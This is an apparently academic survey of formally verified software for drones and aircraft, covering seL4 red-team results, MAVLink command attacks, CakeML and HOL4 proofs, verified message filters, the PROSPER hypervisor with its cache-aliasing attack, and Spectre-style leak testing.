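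The Little Bird retrofit also showed that installing seL4 is not enough to make a system secure. The engineers first moved all the old mission software into one virtual machine, which by itself added no security, because an attacker who got in could still reach everything of value. They gained protection by splitting the software into separate partitions and rewriting the critical parts.

### What the red team tried

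The penetration testers, or red team, had the source code and all the design documents. At the start they had six weeks with each vehicle. They connected to the original quadcopter in flight, told it to ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and took over the controls.

After the first phase of the programme, the red team had another six weeks with the rebuilt quadcopter and could not break in by radio. In the second phase, they were also given administrator access to the camera's Linux partition, to simulate a successful attack on it, and could run any code there. They destroyed the camera application during a flight but could not get out of the partition or disrupt the quadcopter's flight. They had no more success with the Little Bird. In their final report, they said they had found no memory corruption or breach of isolation in the verified components.

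This is some of the best evidence that proofs of this kind make a practical difference, since capable people with inside knowledge took over the original but failed to take over the replacement. However, physical access and hardware attacks were out of scope, and a hostile state might try for much longer than six weeks.

Two attacks on the Little Bird's mission computer during a flight in February 2017 show both the benefits and the limits of isolation. In the first, a small computer plugged into a USB socket posed as a keyboard and repeatedly ordered the camera to fold away. This attack worked on the old software, but the new software confined it to the data recorder's partition.

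The second attack exploited a flight mode in which the helicopter circles whatever point the camera is looking at. Boeing's engineers altered the camera software so that it reported a point on a mountain outside the permitted area. seL4 did not block this message because the camera was authorized to send such positions. A geofence stopped the attack by making the helicopter loiter before it crossed the boundary. The geofence is a runtime monitor, a component that checks each action while the system runs and overrides those that break a rule.

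The worst problems during development were driver bugs rather than attacks. One driver failed to clear an interrupt properly, which made the quadcopter fail under heavy load. The team fixed it only two weeks before a demonstration, after at least a person-month of work. Another driver's clock ran 33% slow. Isolation can stop a faulty driver from corrupting other components, but the aircraft still needs the driver to work.

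### Harmful commands in valid form

Amorim, Taylor and colleagues (2025), in *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks*, argue that an aircraft built like this remains open to anyone who can send valid commands. Their examples use MAVLink, a common protocol for drones with more than 300 commands, and two popular autopilots, ArduPilot and PX4:

- PX4 lets a ground station change the maximum pitch rate, which limits how fast the nose can swing up or down. The default is 220 degrees per second and the permitted maximum is 1,800. Earlier researchers found that with two other settings high, a rate of 221 was enough to cause a crash.
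- ArduPilot's manual says that the parachute should not open while the drone is climbing, but the software did not enforce this.
- A ground station announces how many waypoints it will send. In one real incident, a pilot's repeated uploads left old waypoints in memory, and the drone later began to follow them instead of its new mission.

An attacker who controls the ground station can send all these commands with a valid signature. This is more an objection to the property the team chose to prove than a flaw in the HACMS proofs, because Cofer and colleagues deliberately left authorised users free to destroy the aircraft. The Little Bird did not follow that principle strictly, since its geofence in the final demonstration was also designed to reject a route from its own ground station.

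Amorim and colleagues propose a runtime monitor called DATUM, which checks the order and content of messages against rules that engineers write. With the monitor alone, an attacker who controls the drone's network software could bypass the checks by sending messages straight to the autopilot. To prevent this, Amorim and colleagues put the network software in one virtual machine on seL4, and the monitor and the autopilot in another. The network software can only place MAVLink messages in a shared region of memory, and the monitor checks them before the autopilot acts on them.

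The researchers tested the design in simulation, running current versions of both autopilots on an emulated ARM computer. During a mission with 25 waypoints, the average message delay rose from 3.4 to 4.1 milliseconds for ArduPilot and from 1.0 to 6.9 milliseconds for PX4. Isolation, rather than the monitor, caused nearly all of the PX4 increase. Memory use increased by about 46 megabytes in each case. The drones remained controllable, and the monitor recognised all three attacks when the researchers sent it the messages.

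These results show that the design's overhead is acceptable, but they provide much less evidence of how well it resists attack. The researchers wrote rules for three known attacks and checked that the rules caught them. They did not report a test in which an attacker took over the network software and tried to get past the monitor, which is the threat the combined design is meant to counter.

Writing good rules is also difficult. To prevent the pitch-rate attack, Amorim and colleagues suggest a limit proportional to the product of three other settings. One of these is zero by default, so on a standard PX4 the monitor would reject every positive pitch rate, including the default. The limit also loosens as the other settings rise, although the crash occurred when two of them were high. They offer the formula only as an illustration, but a monitor would enforce it as written.

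A strict rule can also prevent a skilled operator from doing something useful. Amorim and colleagues mention that such an operator might open the parachute early to slow a drone before a collision. They think protection against ordinary mistakes outweighs this drawback, and engineers can adjust the rules. That seems right for a small commercial drone, but the case for leaving the choice to the operator is stronger for a military aircraft.

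### seL4 on autonomous aircraft today

Few drones run software written from scratch for security. Amorim and colleagues note that the autopilot from HACMS never came into wide use despite its guarantees, and that seL4 is hard to work with because it lacks even a built-in file system. A newer toolkit, Microkit, makes it easier to set up isolated components. Supporting new processors also requires revising the proofs. The move from ARM to Intel changed about half of seL4's code and affected nearly all of its proofs, so recent work on using language models for seL4 verification could be very useful.

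Designers now tend to keep existing software and confine it. Amorim and colleagues did this with the two autopilots, and Collins Aerospace, the successor to Rockwell Collins, has demonstrated seL4 with autonomy software in a virtual machine. The route planner on Alice and Bob's aircraft would fit well in such a virtual machine. If compromised, it could not access the keys or the payload, but it could still send a dangerous route through its permitted channel. Collins Aerospace therefore places filters on such channels and builds the filters with proofs in HOL4.

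## Carrying proofs from specifications to compiled code

Chin's theorems are about mathematical functions in HOL4, but a filter on seL4 and the secure state machine on Alice and Bob's aircraft are programs. If a programmer translates the functions into C by hand, the theorems do not cover the C program, and it is easy to introduce a difference without noticing. For example, the defence against replayed orders rejects any order whose number is not higher than that of the last accepted order. The number has no upper limit in HOL4, but in C it would probably be an unsigned 32-bit integer, which cannot exceed 4,294,967,295. If a faulty ground station signs an order with that number, the aircraft will refuse every later order, although the HOL4 model would accept order 4,294,967,296.

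### Refinement

A refinement proof rules out such differences. It shows that a more detailed description, such as code, allows only behaviour that the abstract description allows. Let abs be a function that turns a run of the code into a run of the model by forgetting details, such as where in memory the program keeps its list of premises. The code refines the model M if

for every r in Runs(Code), abs(r) is in Runs(M).

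If every run of M satisfies the property P, then so does abs(r) for every run r of the code, so nobody has to prove P again. This works well for properties such as "the payload never releases without a valid order". It can fail for properties such as "a valid order eventually takes effect", because if M has runs that stop early, a program that halts at once refines M.

The seL4 team wrote its kernel in C and then proved refinement, which was laborious. HOL4 users have a much easier option for many smaller components. They define the component as a HOL4 function, translate it automatically into CakeML, a dialect of Standard ML, and compile the result with a compiler that has been proved correct in HOL4.

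### From a HOL4 function to a CakeML program

After an engineer defines the aircraft's next-state function in HOL4, the translator that Magnus Myreen and Scott Owens developed writes a CakeML program for it and proves that the two give the same results. The translator proves a new theorem for each function, so a bug in it would make the proof fail instead of producing a wrong program with a proof attached. CakeML's integers have no upper limit, so the check on order numbers means the same in the program as in HOL4.

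The theorem can have preconditions. *A Verified Certificate Checker for Finite-Precision Error Bounds in Coq and HOL4* (2017) describes using the translator on a program that checks bounds on rounding errors, and explains that the preconditions exclude run-time exceptions. A typical precondition is that a divisor is never zero. The engineer has to prove this because dividing by zero raises an exception in CakeML but returns 0 in HOL4.

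The same project also had a version of the checker in Coq. OCaml's ordinary compiler, which has no correctness proof, compiled that version, so only the HOL4 version became a verified binary. Even in the HOL4 version, the code that reads the input file was unverified. On an aircraft, the equivalent code would turn bytes from the radio into commands, and an attacker would probably target it first.

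### What the compiler theorem promises

Tan, Myreen and colleagues (2019), in *The verified CakeML compiler backend*, describe a compiler that translates programs through 12 intermediate languages into machine code for five types of processor. They proved that each step preserves the program's behaviour. They also ran the compiler on its own source code inside HOL4, producing a machine-code version of the compiler with a proof of its correctness.

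A behaviour here is the sequence of a program's inputs and outputs, which may be infinite, together with how the program ends, if it does. Leaving out the compiler's settings and the model of the outside world, the theorem in Gómez-Londoño, Åman Pohjola and colleagues (2020), in *Do You Have Space for Dessert?*, is

Machine(compile(prog)) ⊆ Source(prog) ∪ Early(prog).

Source(prog) is the set of behaviours that CakeML's definition allows for prog. Early(prog) contains every initial part of those behaviours, each followed by an exit with an out-of-memory error. The machine code therefore either behaves exactly as the source program would, or does so up to some point and then exits with that error.

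Tan and colleagues list four assumptions:

- The settings of the compiler and the model of the processor are well formed.
- The machine starts in the state that CakeML expects.
- Nothing outside the program changes CakeML's memory.
- Foreign functions, which are routines in other languages that the program calls, behave as their model describes.

seL4 helps with the third, since it keeps other components out of the program's memory.

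If the source program never releases the payload without a valid order, the machine code never does either, because stopping early cannot add a release. But Bob's valid order may arrive after the program has stopped. Tan and colleagues point out that a useless compiler, whose programs all run out of memory immediately, would also satisfy the theorem. Running a few compiled programs rules out such a compiler, but it does not show that a particular program will have enough memory for a whole mission.

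To prove that, an engineer needs a bound on memory. Gómez-Londoño and colleagues identify four reasons for an early exit: the program runs out of space for its data, runs out of stack (the memory that keeps track of unfinished function calls), tries to create an object too long for its length field, or uses an instruction that the processor lacks. They define a condition that excludes all four and prove that under it

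Machine(compile(prog)) = Source(prog).

With equality, "eventually" properties carry over too. But the engineer then has to reason about the program in one of the compiler's intermediate languages, and generally cannot reuse the analysis of one module in a different program. The condition also does not cover memory that foreign functions use.

The theorem does not cover timing, since a behaviour records the order of inputs and outputs but not when they happen. CakeML reclaims unused memory by garbage collection, which can pause a program whenever it needs more space. A pause may not matter in a filter for flight plans, but it could be dangerous in the loop that keeps a helicopter level. *Verifying Device Drivers with Pancake* (2025) presents Pancake, a language without garbage collection, and therefore without these pauses, that reuses the lower half of the CakeML compiler. Its compiler theorem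 guarantees the same inputs and outputs if the program has enough stack space, and its developers have proved a sufficient bound. The theorem still does not guarantee that a program will meet a deadline.

A CakeML program needs foreign functions to communicate with a radio or with seL4. These functions are usually written in C, and the theorem assumes they are correct. The driver bugs that delayed the HACMS quadcopter were in this kind of code.

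Many engineers would rather write loops and assignments than HOL4 functions. The programming language Dafny lets them do so and state what each method requires and ensures, which an automatic verifier then checks. Amazon's cloud division used it to rebuild its authorisation engine, which does a similar job to the policy checker on the aircraft. But Dafny's verifier and compiler have no correctness proofs, and researchers have found soundness bugs in both. Nezamabadi, Myreen and Tan (2025), in *Verified VCG and Verified Compiler for Dafny*, built verified counterparts in HOL4 for a subset of the language with loops, arrays and recursive methods. Their compiler produces CakeML, so what a programmer proves about the Dafny source also holds for the compiled program. So far they have compiled and run 18 examples, including binary search, and they rely on an extended version of Dafny's unverified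 front end to read the source.

### A filter for waypoints

DARPA's Cyber Assured Systems Engineering programme (CASE) set out to give designers tools for building in resistance to attack from the start. For the Collins Aerospace team, this largely meant automating what it had prototyped in HACMS. Hardin, Slind and colleagues (2020), in *Synthesis of Verified Architectural Components for Critical Systems*, start from a model of the whole system in AADL, an industrial language for describing components and their connections. The engineer adds a rule to the model for what counts as a well-formed waypoint:

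wf(r) ⟺ −90 ≤ r.latitude ≤ 90 and −180 ≤ r.longitude ≤ 180 and 0 ≤ r.altitude ≤ 15,000.

The values are whole numbers, which is too coarse for navigation but keeps the example small. The waypoint reaches the aircraft as bytes, which are numbers from 0 to 255. Latitude takes one byte, and longitude and altitude take two each. Suppose that the more significant byte comes first and that negative numbers have their usual form, in which −1 is 255 in one byte and 65,535 in two. The bytes that satisfy the rule are then

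| Field | Allowed values | Allowed bytes |
|---|---|---|
| Latitude | −90 to 90 | 0–90 or 166–255 |
| Longitude | −180 to 180 | 0 then 0–180, or 255 then 76–255 |
| Altitude | 0 to 15,000 | 0–57 then any byte, or 58 then 0–152 |

The last column, read from top to bottom, is a regular expression R, a pattern that describes a set of strings. HOL4's library includes a verified compiler that turns a regular expression into a finite automaton, which reads one byte at a time and stores only which of a few states it is in. Nine states are enough for R, including one for input that has already been rejected.

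A waypoint near Mesa, Arizona, at latitude 33, longitude −112 and altitude 1,500, becomes the bytes 33, 255, 144, 5, 220. The automaton accepts 33 as a latitude. The 255 means the longitude is negative, so the next byte must be at least 76, and the automaton accepts 144. After reading 5, it accepts any final byte. If an attacker changes the latitude to 100, the automaton rejects the message at the first byte. Of the roughly 1.1 trillion five-byte strings, it accepts 181 × 361 × 15,001, or about 980 million, fewer than one in a thousand.

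HOL4 then proves automatically that

for every waypoint r, wf(r) ⟺ encode(r) ∈ L(R),

where encode turns a waypoint into bytes and L(R) is the set of strings that R describes. The proof may need the encoding to be reversible. If encode simply dropped whatever did not fit, latitude 300 would become the byte 44, which is also the encoding of a perfectly good latitude.

This theorem covers only strings that encode some waypoint. If R also accepted a 200-byte string of malicious code, the theorem would still be true, because no waypoint has that encoding. The R above accepts no such strings, but an auditor should ask for a theorem that covers every string. *Take a SEAT* (Amundson, Cofer and colleagues, 2020) states the rule for every string, so that a string is good if and only if it splits into pieces whose values lie within the bounds.

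The filter is a short CakeML loop that receives a message, runs the automaton on it and forwards it if the automaton accepts. Hardin and colleagues prove that if every incoming message ends with a zero byte and is at most 256 bytes long, the loop runs forever and sends exactly the incoming messages that match R, in the same order. The theorem covers both directions, as Chin's transition theorems do, so a filter that blocked every message would not satisfy it.

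The condition about the zero byte is easy to overlook. The program treats the first zero byte as the end of the message, but in the encoding chosen above, every longitude from 0 to 180 begins with one. The filter would cut off a waypoint in Germany after its latitude and discard it, and both theorems would still be true. The engineer has to choose an encoding without zero bytes or change the program to track the message's length.

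The CakeML theorem carries the result to machine code, but it weakens the guarantee that the loop runs forever to "liveness unless we run out of memory". Hardin and colleagues do not expect the loop to run out of memory, since it needs no more on its thousandth message than on its first. They ran the ready-made compiler outside HOL4, which takes seconds. Compiling inside HOL4 takes hours, but would have given a theorem about the exact bytes of the filter.

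### Longer messages

Regular expressions cannot describe a message in which one field determines the length of another. The aircraft in the CASE project received such messages. A search task, for example, could contain a list of up to 1,024 points. Slind (2021), in *Specifying Message Formats with Contiguity Types*, introduced a notation for them, in which a list of whole numbers might be

{len : u16, elts : i32[len]}.

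The matching program reads the two-byte field len, stores its value, and then tries to match that many four-byte numbers. If len is 5 and only twelve bytes follow, the match fails.

Slind proved in HOL4 that every string the matcher accepts has the right format, which means the matcher rejects malformed messages. He had not yet attempted to prove the converse, that the matcher accepts every string with the right format. Without that proof, a filter might discard a valid order, which could also endanger an aircraft that needs a new route.

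A filter also can't block a harmful input that falls within its bounds. The waypoint filter accepts any point on Earth, including one in enemy territory or inside a mountain. Amorim and colleagues discuss a pitch-rate setting that can crash the drone at a value within PX4's official limits, so a filter that used those limits would accept that value.

### BriefCASE on a surveillance aircraft

The CASE team combined these pieces in a toolset called BriefCASE. *Cyber Assured Systems Engineering at Scale* (Cofer, Amundson and colleagues, 2022) applies it to an uncrewed surveillance aircraft. The original mission computer had four software components: a radio, a route planner, a manager that passes on a few waypoints at a time, and a link to the flight computer. The planner was existing software for Linux.

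Two analysis tools examined the AADL model and identified the ground station and the planner as the main sources of attack. The engineers added seven requirements, which concerned trust in the ground station, the integrity of messages and the behaviour of the software in flight. Amundson and colleagues had matched problems to remedies in much the same way for an earlier version of the design:

| Problem | Remedy |
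|---|---|
| A command names an unknown operating region | Filter |
| A search task contains an impossible coordinate | Filter |
| The planner's route contains an impossible coordinate | Filter |
| The planner's route enters a forbidden zone | Monitor |
| The planner does not answer a request | Monitor |
| An attacker compromises open-source software on board | Virtual machine |
| An attacker compromises the ground station | Attestation |

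In attestation, the aircraft requests signed measurements of the software running on the ground station and accepts the station's commands only if the measurements match the expected values. This would detect altered software at Bob's station, but not whether Bob himself is dishonest.

The 2022 design has four filters, two monitors, an attestation manager, and a gate that blocks messages from untrusted stations. The planner runs in a Linux virtual machine on seL4. Each filter and monitor has a contract stating what it assumes about its inputs and guarantees about its outputs. The model checker AGREE verifies that the contracts are compatible, for example that the filter after the planner guarantees what the waypoint manager assumes. The tool SPLAT uses HOL4 to generate CakeML code for each filter and monitor and to prove that the code meets its contract.

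Cofer and colleagues ran the result on a small ARM computer with a fully verified version of seL4 and report that it withstood "a variety of cyber attacks". They do not say how many attacks there were or who devised them, so this is much weaker evidence than the red team's weeks of work on the HACMS aircraft.

A second trial tested whether engineers with no experience of formal methods could use the tools. A product team at Collins Aerospace used BriefCASE to add wireless tablets to the avionics of the CH-47F, a military transport helicopter. The researchers helped with the contracts. The team finished on time and within budget, though it had to optimise its complex monitors because they needed more processing time than expected. The demonstration took place in a laboratory with the helicopter's electronics.

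Several parts of these systems had no proof:

- In the 2020 work on filters, no theorem connected the filter proofs in HOL4 with the seL4 proofs in Isabelle/HOL.
- A tool called HAMR generated the code that passes messages between components. An automatic solver checked that the seL4 configuration allowed the same flows of information as the AADL model, but this does not establish that the generated code delivers each message correctly.
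- Designers had to work out how long each component might take, by testing or separate analysis.
- On the helicopter, engineers wrote the network adapters and proxies by hand, and nobody had updated the seL4 proofs for that processor.

Moving from demonstration to product has been slow. *Integration of seL4 in a Flight Vehicle Mission System* (Cofer, 2025) still lists a network guard and a behaviour monitor among the next steps for Collins Aerospace's autonomy software on seL4. The seL4 version had so far flown only in simulation.

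### Bugs in verified programs

A recent experiment with Lean illustrates what attackers can find in a verified program. Ten AI agents had written lean-zip, a version of the widely used compression library zlib, and proved theorems about it. One of the main theorems is that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than a gigabyte returns the original.

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) describes how its author had a Claude agent attack a program verified in Lean. The author first removed the theorems and documentation so that the agent would not give up if it learned that the code had proofs. The agent relied mainly on fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of strange inputs to see whether it crashes. Sixteen fuzzers tried 105 million inputs in about 19 hours. They found no memory errors in the verified code, but the agent found two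 bugs outside it.

The first bug was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that supports every compiled Lean program. To store n bytes, the runtime computed the memory it needed as 24 + n bytes. If n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the largest number that fits in 64 bits, the sum wraps around to 23. The runtime then reserved only 23 bytes but allowed up to 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes to be read into them. An attacker could trigger this with a 156-byte ZIP file that had 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes as the declared size of its contents. The bug affected every version of Lean 4 up to that point.

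The second bug was in lean-zip's ZIP archive reader. It tried to reserve as much memory as the size recorded in the file, without checking that size, so a tiny file could crash the program. The standard unzip program checks the recorded size against the actual size of the file.

The title is a little unfair to Lean, because neither bug contradicts a theorem. One bug was in the archive reader, about which nobody had proved anything. The runtime bug was in the trusted computing base, the software that the proof does not cover but that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold. In Lean's logic, a byte array is a mathematical sequence, which cannot overflow. The round-trip theorem applies only to files that lean-zip itself has compressed, and an attacker would send other files. A compressor and decompressor that both copied their input unchanged would also satisfy the theorem.

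Earlier studies found a similar pattern. In 2011 Xuejun Yang and colleagues tested C compilers on randomly generated programs. According to Tan and colleagues, the tests exposed flaws in all of them except for the verified part of CompCert, a C compiler with a correctness proof. CompCert's unverified front end had bugs. In 2017 Pedro Fonseca and colleagues examined three verified distributed systems, which are programs that keep several computers in agreement. They found 16 bugs, mostly where verified code met unverified code, and none in the protocols.

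CakeML would have prevented part of the runtime bug. The compiler proof covers its garbage collector and large-number routines, and a program exits if it requests an array that is too long. But the oversized read happened in a C function that copies data from a file, and a CakeML program would also use a foreign function for that. Engineers who use the CASE filters should therefore test the C code that receives and sends messages at least as thoroughly as they would if the filters had no proofs.

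## Between the machine code and the chip

The compiler theorems in HOL4 end with machine code, a list of numbers whose effect depends on the processor. A proof can only use a mathematical description of the processor, usually an instruction-set model, which specifies how each instruction changes memory and the registers (the processor's small working stores).

### The ARM model in HOL4

HOL4 proofs about ARM machine code generally rely on a model that researchers at Cambridge began in 2000. *Translation Validation for a Verified OS Kernel* (Sewell, Myreen and Klein, 2013) describes its history. Anthony Fox first proved in HOL4 that the design of an early commercial processor, the ARM6, correctly implements version 3 of the instruction set. The Cambridge group then extended the model to versions 4 to 7. No proof connects these later versions to a chip, so Fox and Myreen tested the model against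 real processors.

Tests can miss errors. In *Validation of Abstract Side-Channel Models for Computer Architectures*, Nemati, Buiras and colleagues (2020) found an error in HOL4's model of ARM version 8, which several projects, including CakeML, had already used. The instruction CBNZ makes the processor jump if a register is not zero, and CBZ makes it jump if the register is zero. In the model, both instructions jumped if the register was zero.

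Suppose a register holds 1 if the signature on Bob's order is good and 0 if it is bad. The program should skip the release on 0, so the right instruction is CBZ. If a programmer or a compiler used CBNZ by mistake, a proof based on the faulty model would still succeed, but the real aircraft would release the payload only when the signature was bad. A single test on the real chip would reveal such an obvious error, which is a good reason to test verified programs too.

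### Checking seL4's binary

The ARM model is so detailed that working with it by hand is hopeless. Myreen's decompiler, a tool inside HOL4, turns machine code into an ordinary mathematical function and proves that the two agree. Sewell and colleagues illustrate it with a C function that returns the average of two whole numbers, (i + j) / 2. The standard compiler gcc translates this into three instructions, which add two registers, shift the sum right by one binary place and return. From the numbers that encode these instructions, the decompiler produces the function

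avg(r0, r1) = (r1 + r0) >>> 1

and the theorem

{R0 = r0, R1 = r1, R14 = a, PC = p} code at p {R0 = avg(r0, r1), PC = a}.

PC is the address of the next instruction and R14 holds the address to return to. The theorem means that if the processor starts at the code with r0 and r1 in its first two registers, it will reach the return address with avg(r0, r1) in the first one. The function avg reproduces even the program's mistakes. Sums wrap around at 2³², so it returns 852,516,352 as the average of three billion and three billion.

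The original seL4 proofs covered the C code and assumed that gcc, which has no correctness proof, compiled it correctly. Sewell and colleagues removed most of the need for that assumption by checking gcc's output for this one program. They translated the C code's meaning from Isabelle/HOL, and the functions decompiled from the binary in HOL4, into a common language of simple flow charts. Two automatic solvers then tried to prove, function by function, that the binary does only what the C code allows. If gcc had miscompiled one of these functions, its proof should have failed.

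With gcc at its first level of optimisation, the binary had 11,736 instructions in 260 functions. The solvers succeeded on 234 of them and failed on none. The tool did not attempt the other 26, most of which operate the hardware directly and had no proof at the C level either. At the second level, the usual setting for fast code, only 145 of 225 proofs succeeded. Of the rest, 18 failed, mostly because gcc had restructured loops in ways the tool could not handle. The better-verified binary is therefore 15 to 20% slower on system calls. Sewell and colleagues found no real compiler bugs but did find small mismatches between gcc's interpretation of C and the one used in the proofs.

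The translation from HOL4's functions into flow charts had no proof, and no prover kernel checks the solvers' answers. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, acknowledge that the result is therefore not strictly an end-to-end theorem in Isabelle/HOL. They still have to trust the hardware, the start-up code, the handwritten assembly code and the cache management. Sewell adapted the method to timing in a later doctoral thesis.

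### The PROSPER hypervisor

A hypervisor is a small program that runs an operating system as a guest and controls what the guest can reach. The PROSPER hypervisor, which Nemati developed with colleagues at KTH, keeps Linux apart from small trusted programs on the same ARM processor. On Alice and Bob's aircraft, Linux could run the camera and the planner, and the secure state machine could be one of the trusted programs. Most of PROSPER's proofs are in HOL4.

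The isolation depends on page tables. Programs refer to memory by virtual addresses, and the processor looks each one up in a page table to find the physical address and what the program may do there. Software that can write to the page tables can give itself access to all of memory. But Linux has to change its page tables constantly, for example whenever it starts a program.

PROSPER lets Linux keep the tables in its own memory and prepare them freely, but once a table is ready for use, only the hypervisor can change it. The hypervisor divides memory into blocks of four kilobytes and labels each one as data or as part of a page table. Linux may write only to data blocks. The hypervisor also counts how many page-table entries give Linux write access to each block. To create a new page table,

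1. Linux writes the entries into data blocks.
2. Linux gives up its write access to those blocks, which brings their counts to zero.
3. Linux asks the hypervisor to accept the blocks as a page table.
4. The hypervisor checks every entry. If none reaches outside Linux's share of memory or allows writing to a page table, it changes the labels.

To state the isolation theorem, let Visible(s) be everything Linux can observe in state s, which is its registers, its memory and the settings for address translation. Let Protected(s) be what Linux must not alter, including the memory of the trusted programs and the hypervisor. Suppose that in states s and t Linux is running, the counts are correct and every page table obeys the rules. If one step leads from s to s′ and from t to t′, then

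- an ordinary Linux instruction leaves address translation unchanged;
- an ordinary Linux instruction leaves Protected(s′) = Protected(s);
- Visible(s) = Visible(t) ⟹ Visible(s′) = Visible(t′), for Linux instructions and for hypervisor calls.

The third part has the same form as seL4's theorem about what a component can learn. Nemati and his colleagues also proved that every step keeps the counts correct and the page tables within the rules, so the guarantees hold for runs of any length.

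They first proved the theorem for a simple model, then worked towards proving it for the binary. In the simple model, each hypervisor call is a single step, and the labels and counts are stored outside memory, where Linux cannot access them. A second model puts the labels and counts in memory and makes the hypervisor use virtual addresses, as the real one does. HOL4 proofs connect these two models. The lowest level is an ARM model running the hypervisor's machine code. For this level, they translated the code into the language of BAP, an outside analysis tool, and used a solver to check that the code met conditions generated in HOL4. They completed this last step for only one of the nine calls that manage page tables.

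The C code for managing memory is about 1,200 lines long, and the HOL4 proof is 18,700. Designing, modelling and verifying the nine calls took nine person-months, and work on connecting the models had taken another three by the time the team published its results.

Each level of proof exposed bugs. In the first design, Linux could create unlimited references to a block, so the reference count could overflow. If the count had wrapped round to zero, Linux could have turned the block into a page table while still able to write to it. The second model exposed three more bugs, which Linux could exploit by submitting page tables outside its own memory. The one proof about machine code then exposed a fault that could not appear in either model. The models stored the position of a table entry in ten bits, so it could never exceed 1,023, but the program used a 32-bit register and accepted larger numbers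 from Linux. That seems a strong reason to check the other eight calls in the same way.

The proofs did not cover caches, additional processor cores, devices that write directly to memory, timing, or physical tampering. PROSPER's partitions also could not exchange messages, but the camera and the state machine on a real aircraft would need to.

### One address with two values

In the ARM model, memory is a function from addresses to bytes, so reading an address always gives the last value written there. On a chip with caches, a read can return an older value. An operating system can give one physical location two virtual addresses and mark one as uncached, so that reads and writes through it go straight to main memory. ARM's manuals warn against mixing the two, but an attacker who controls Linux can do so anyway. Nemati and his colleagues used this method to defeat PROSPER's isolation.

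Suppose A is a harmless page-table entry and B is an entry that would give Linux access to the state machine's list of premises.

1. The cache holds a copy of A from an earlier check by the hypervisor.
2. Linux writes B to the same location through the uncached address. Main memory now holds B and the cache still holds A.
3. Linux asks the hypervisor to accept the block as a page table. The hypervisor reads A from the cache and agrees.
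4. The cache drops its copy of A to make room for other data. Nobody has changed that copy, so the cache does not write it back to memory.
5. The processor reads B from main memory and lets Linux in.

In the model without caches, step 2 would overwrite the only copy, and the hypervisor would find B in step 3 and refuse.

The same trick can reveal secrets. The attacker writes 1 through the cached address and 0 through the uncached one, lets a trusted program run, and then reads the uncached address. If the program used memory that competes for the same place in the cache, the cache will have written the 1 back to main memory, and the attacker reads 1 instead of 0. Repeating this for other places in the cache shows which parts of memory the program used, which may depend on its key. On a Raspberry Pi 2, the team extracted a 128-bit encryption key from a service in TrustZone, ARM's protected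 area for sensitive software. The attack needs no clock, so it is not one of the timing channels that the proof explicitly excluded.

The simplest defence is to empty the caches whenever the hypervisor takes over, but this is slow. Starting and ending a process took 195% longer under PROSPER than under plain Linux, and 1,861% longer with this defence. Nemati and his colleagues therefore developed more selective countermeasures and a way to repair the proof. They added caches to the processor model and set out conditions under which the hypervisor's code behaves as it did in the model without caches, so the old theorems about that code still hold. This does not work for Linux, which can misuse the caches, so they proved its isolation again in the new model.

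HOL4 checked the new argument for the hypervisor's integrity and for the behaviour of guest software. The proof that the hypervisor leaks no secrets remained mainly on paper. The experiments covered a single core and its first-level caches, and the team left second-level caches and branch prediction to future work.

### Leaks from instructions that never happened

The Spectre attacks, which researchers made public in 2018, exploit branch prediction. To save time, a processor guesses which way a program will branch and starts on the instructions it expects to need. If the guess is wrong, it discards the results. Consider a program that runs

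if i < n then y = table[a[i]]

where the array a has n entries. An attacker supplies an i that is too large, so that a[i] would be a byte of a secret key. If the processor guesses that the test will succeed, it reads the secret byte and loads the corresponding part of the table into the cache. It then finds the mistake and restores the registers, but the cache keeps what it loaded. By measuring which part of the table is now quick to read, the attacker learns the byte.

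An ordinary instruction-set model describes the registers and memory after each completed instruction. It correctly predicts that the program does not read past the end of the array, and a proof of this remains valid. The leak occurs in parts of the processor that the model omits. It is hardly feasible to model them all, partly because manufacturers do not publish details such as how their branch predictors update their predictions.

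Researchers therefore use a cruder description called an observational model. It adds to each instruction a note of what an attacker might learn from it, for example which part of the cache it used. The model is sound if

two runs have the same observations ⟹ no attacker can tell them apart on the real chip.

If the model is sound, an engineer who proves that a program's observations do not depend on the key can conclude that the program keeps the key secret. But no theorem can establish that the model is sound, because soundness is a claim about a physical chip.

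Scam-V, a tool that Nemati and colleagues built in HOL4, looks for counterexamples to an observational model. It generates a short program and translates it into a form to which it can attach observations. The translation comes with a proof based on HOL4's ARM model. A solver then finds two inputs for which the observational model predicts no difference. Scam-V runs the program on a real processor with each input and compares the contents of the cache. If they differ, the observational model is unsound. *Beyond Over-Protection* (2023), a paper on defences against Spectre, calls this approach relational testing.

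One experiment examined a common defence that divides the cache between attacker and victim. The processor was the Cortex-A53 in a Raspberry Pi 3, whose first-level data cache has 128 sets of lines. The observational model assumed that an attacker with one part of the cache learns nothing about the other. Scam-V ran each test ten times and set aside tests with inconsistent results.

| Attacker's part of the cache | Tests | Inconclusive | Counterexamples |
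|---|---|---|---|
| Sets 61 to 127 | 36,160 | 5,426 | 3,460 |
| Sets 64 to 127 | 37,843 | 6,967 | 0 |

The counterexamples came from the prefetcher, a circuit that detects when a program reads memory at regular intervals and fetches the next items in advance. When the victim read close to the boundary, the prefetcher continued into the attacker's part. A boundary at set 64 falls on the edge of a four-kilobyte memory page, and Nemati and colleagues conjecture that the prefetcher never crosses such an edge.

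The zero in the last row is encouraging, but it depends on which programs Scam-V tried. In another experiment, the researchers tested a model they expected to be sound. Random programs gave no counterexamples in 20,256 tests, but programs designed to trigger particular features of the cache gave 21 in about 46,000. One cause was that the processor sometimes removes data from the cache before the available space is full, which is undocumented behavior.

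In 2020 Nemati and colleagues also described the Cortex-A53 as resistant to Spectre, citing ARM's guidance that it does not execute instructions speculatively. A year later, an extended version of Scam-V found a leak on the same chip. Scam-V's developers linked the leak to speculative execution and named it SiSCLoak. Engineers who rely on a manufacturer's description of a chip are therefore making an assumption worth testing.

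### VIPER

In the 1980s, Britain's Royal Signals and Radar Establishment, a defence laboratory, designed a microprocessor called VIPER for uses where failure could kill people. The designers kept it simple enough to verify. They described it at four levels: what each instruction does, the main steps in carrying it out, the blocks of circuitry, and the individual logic gates.

Avra Cohn, at Cambridge, used HOL, the ancestor of HOL4, to prove that the description of the main steps agrees with the description of the instructions. She then began the much larger task of connecting the blocks of circuitry to the levels above, but completed only part of it. The laboratory relied on a systematic form of simulation for the gates.

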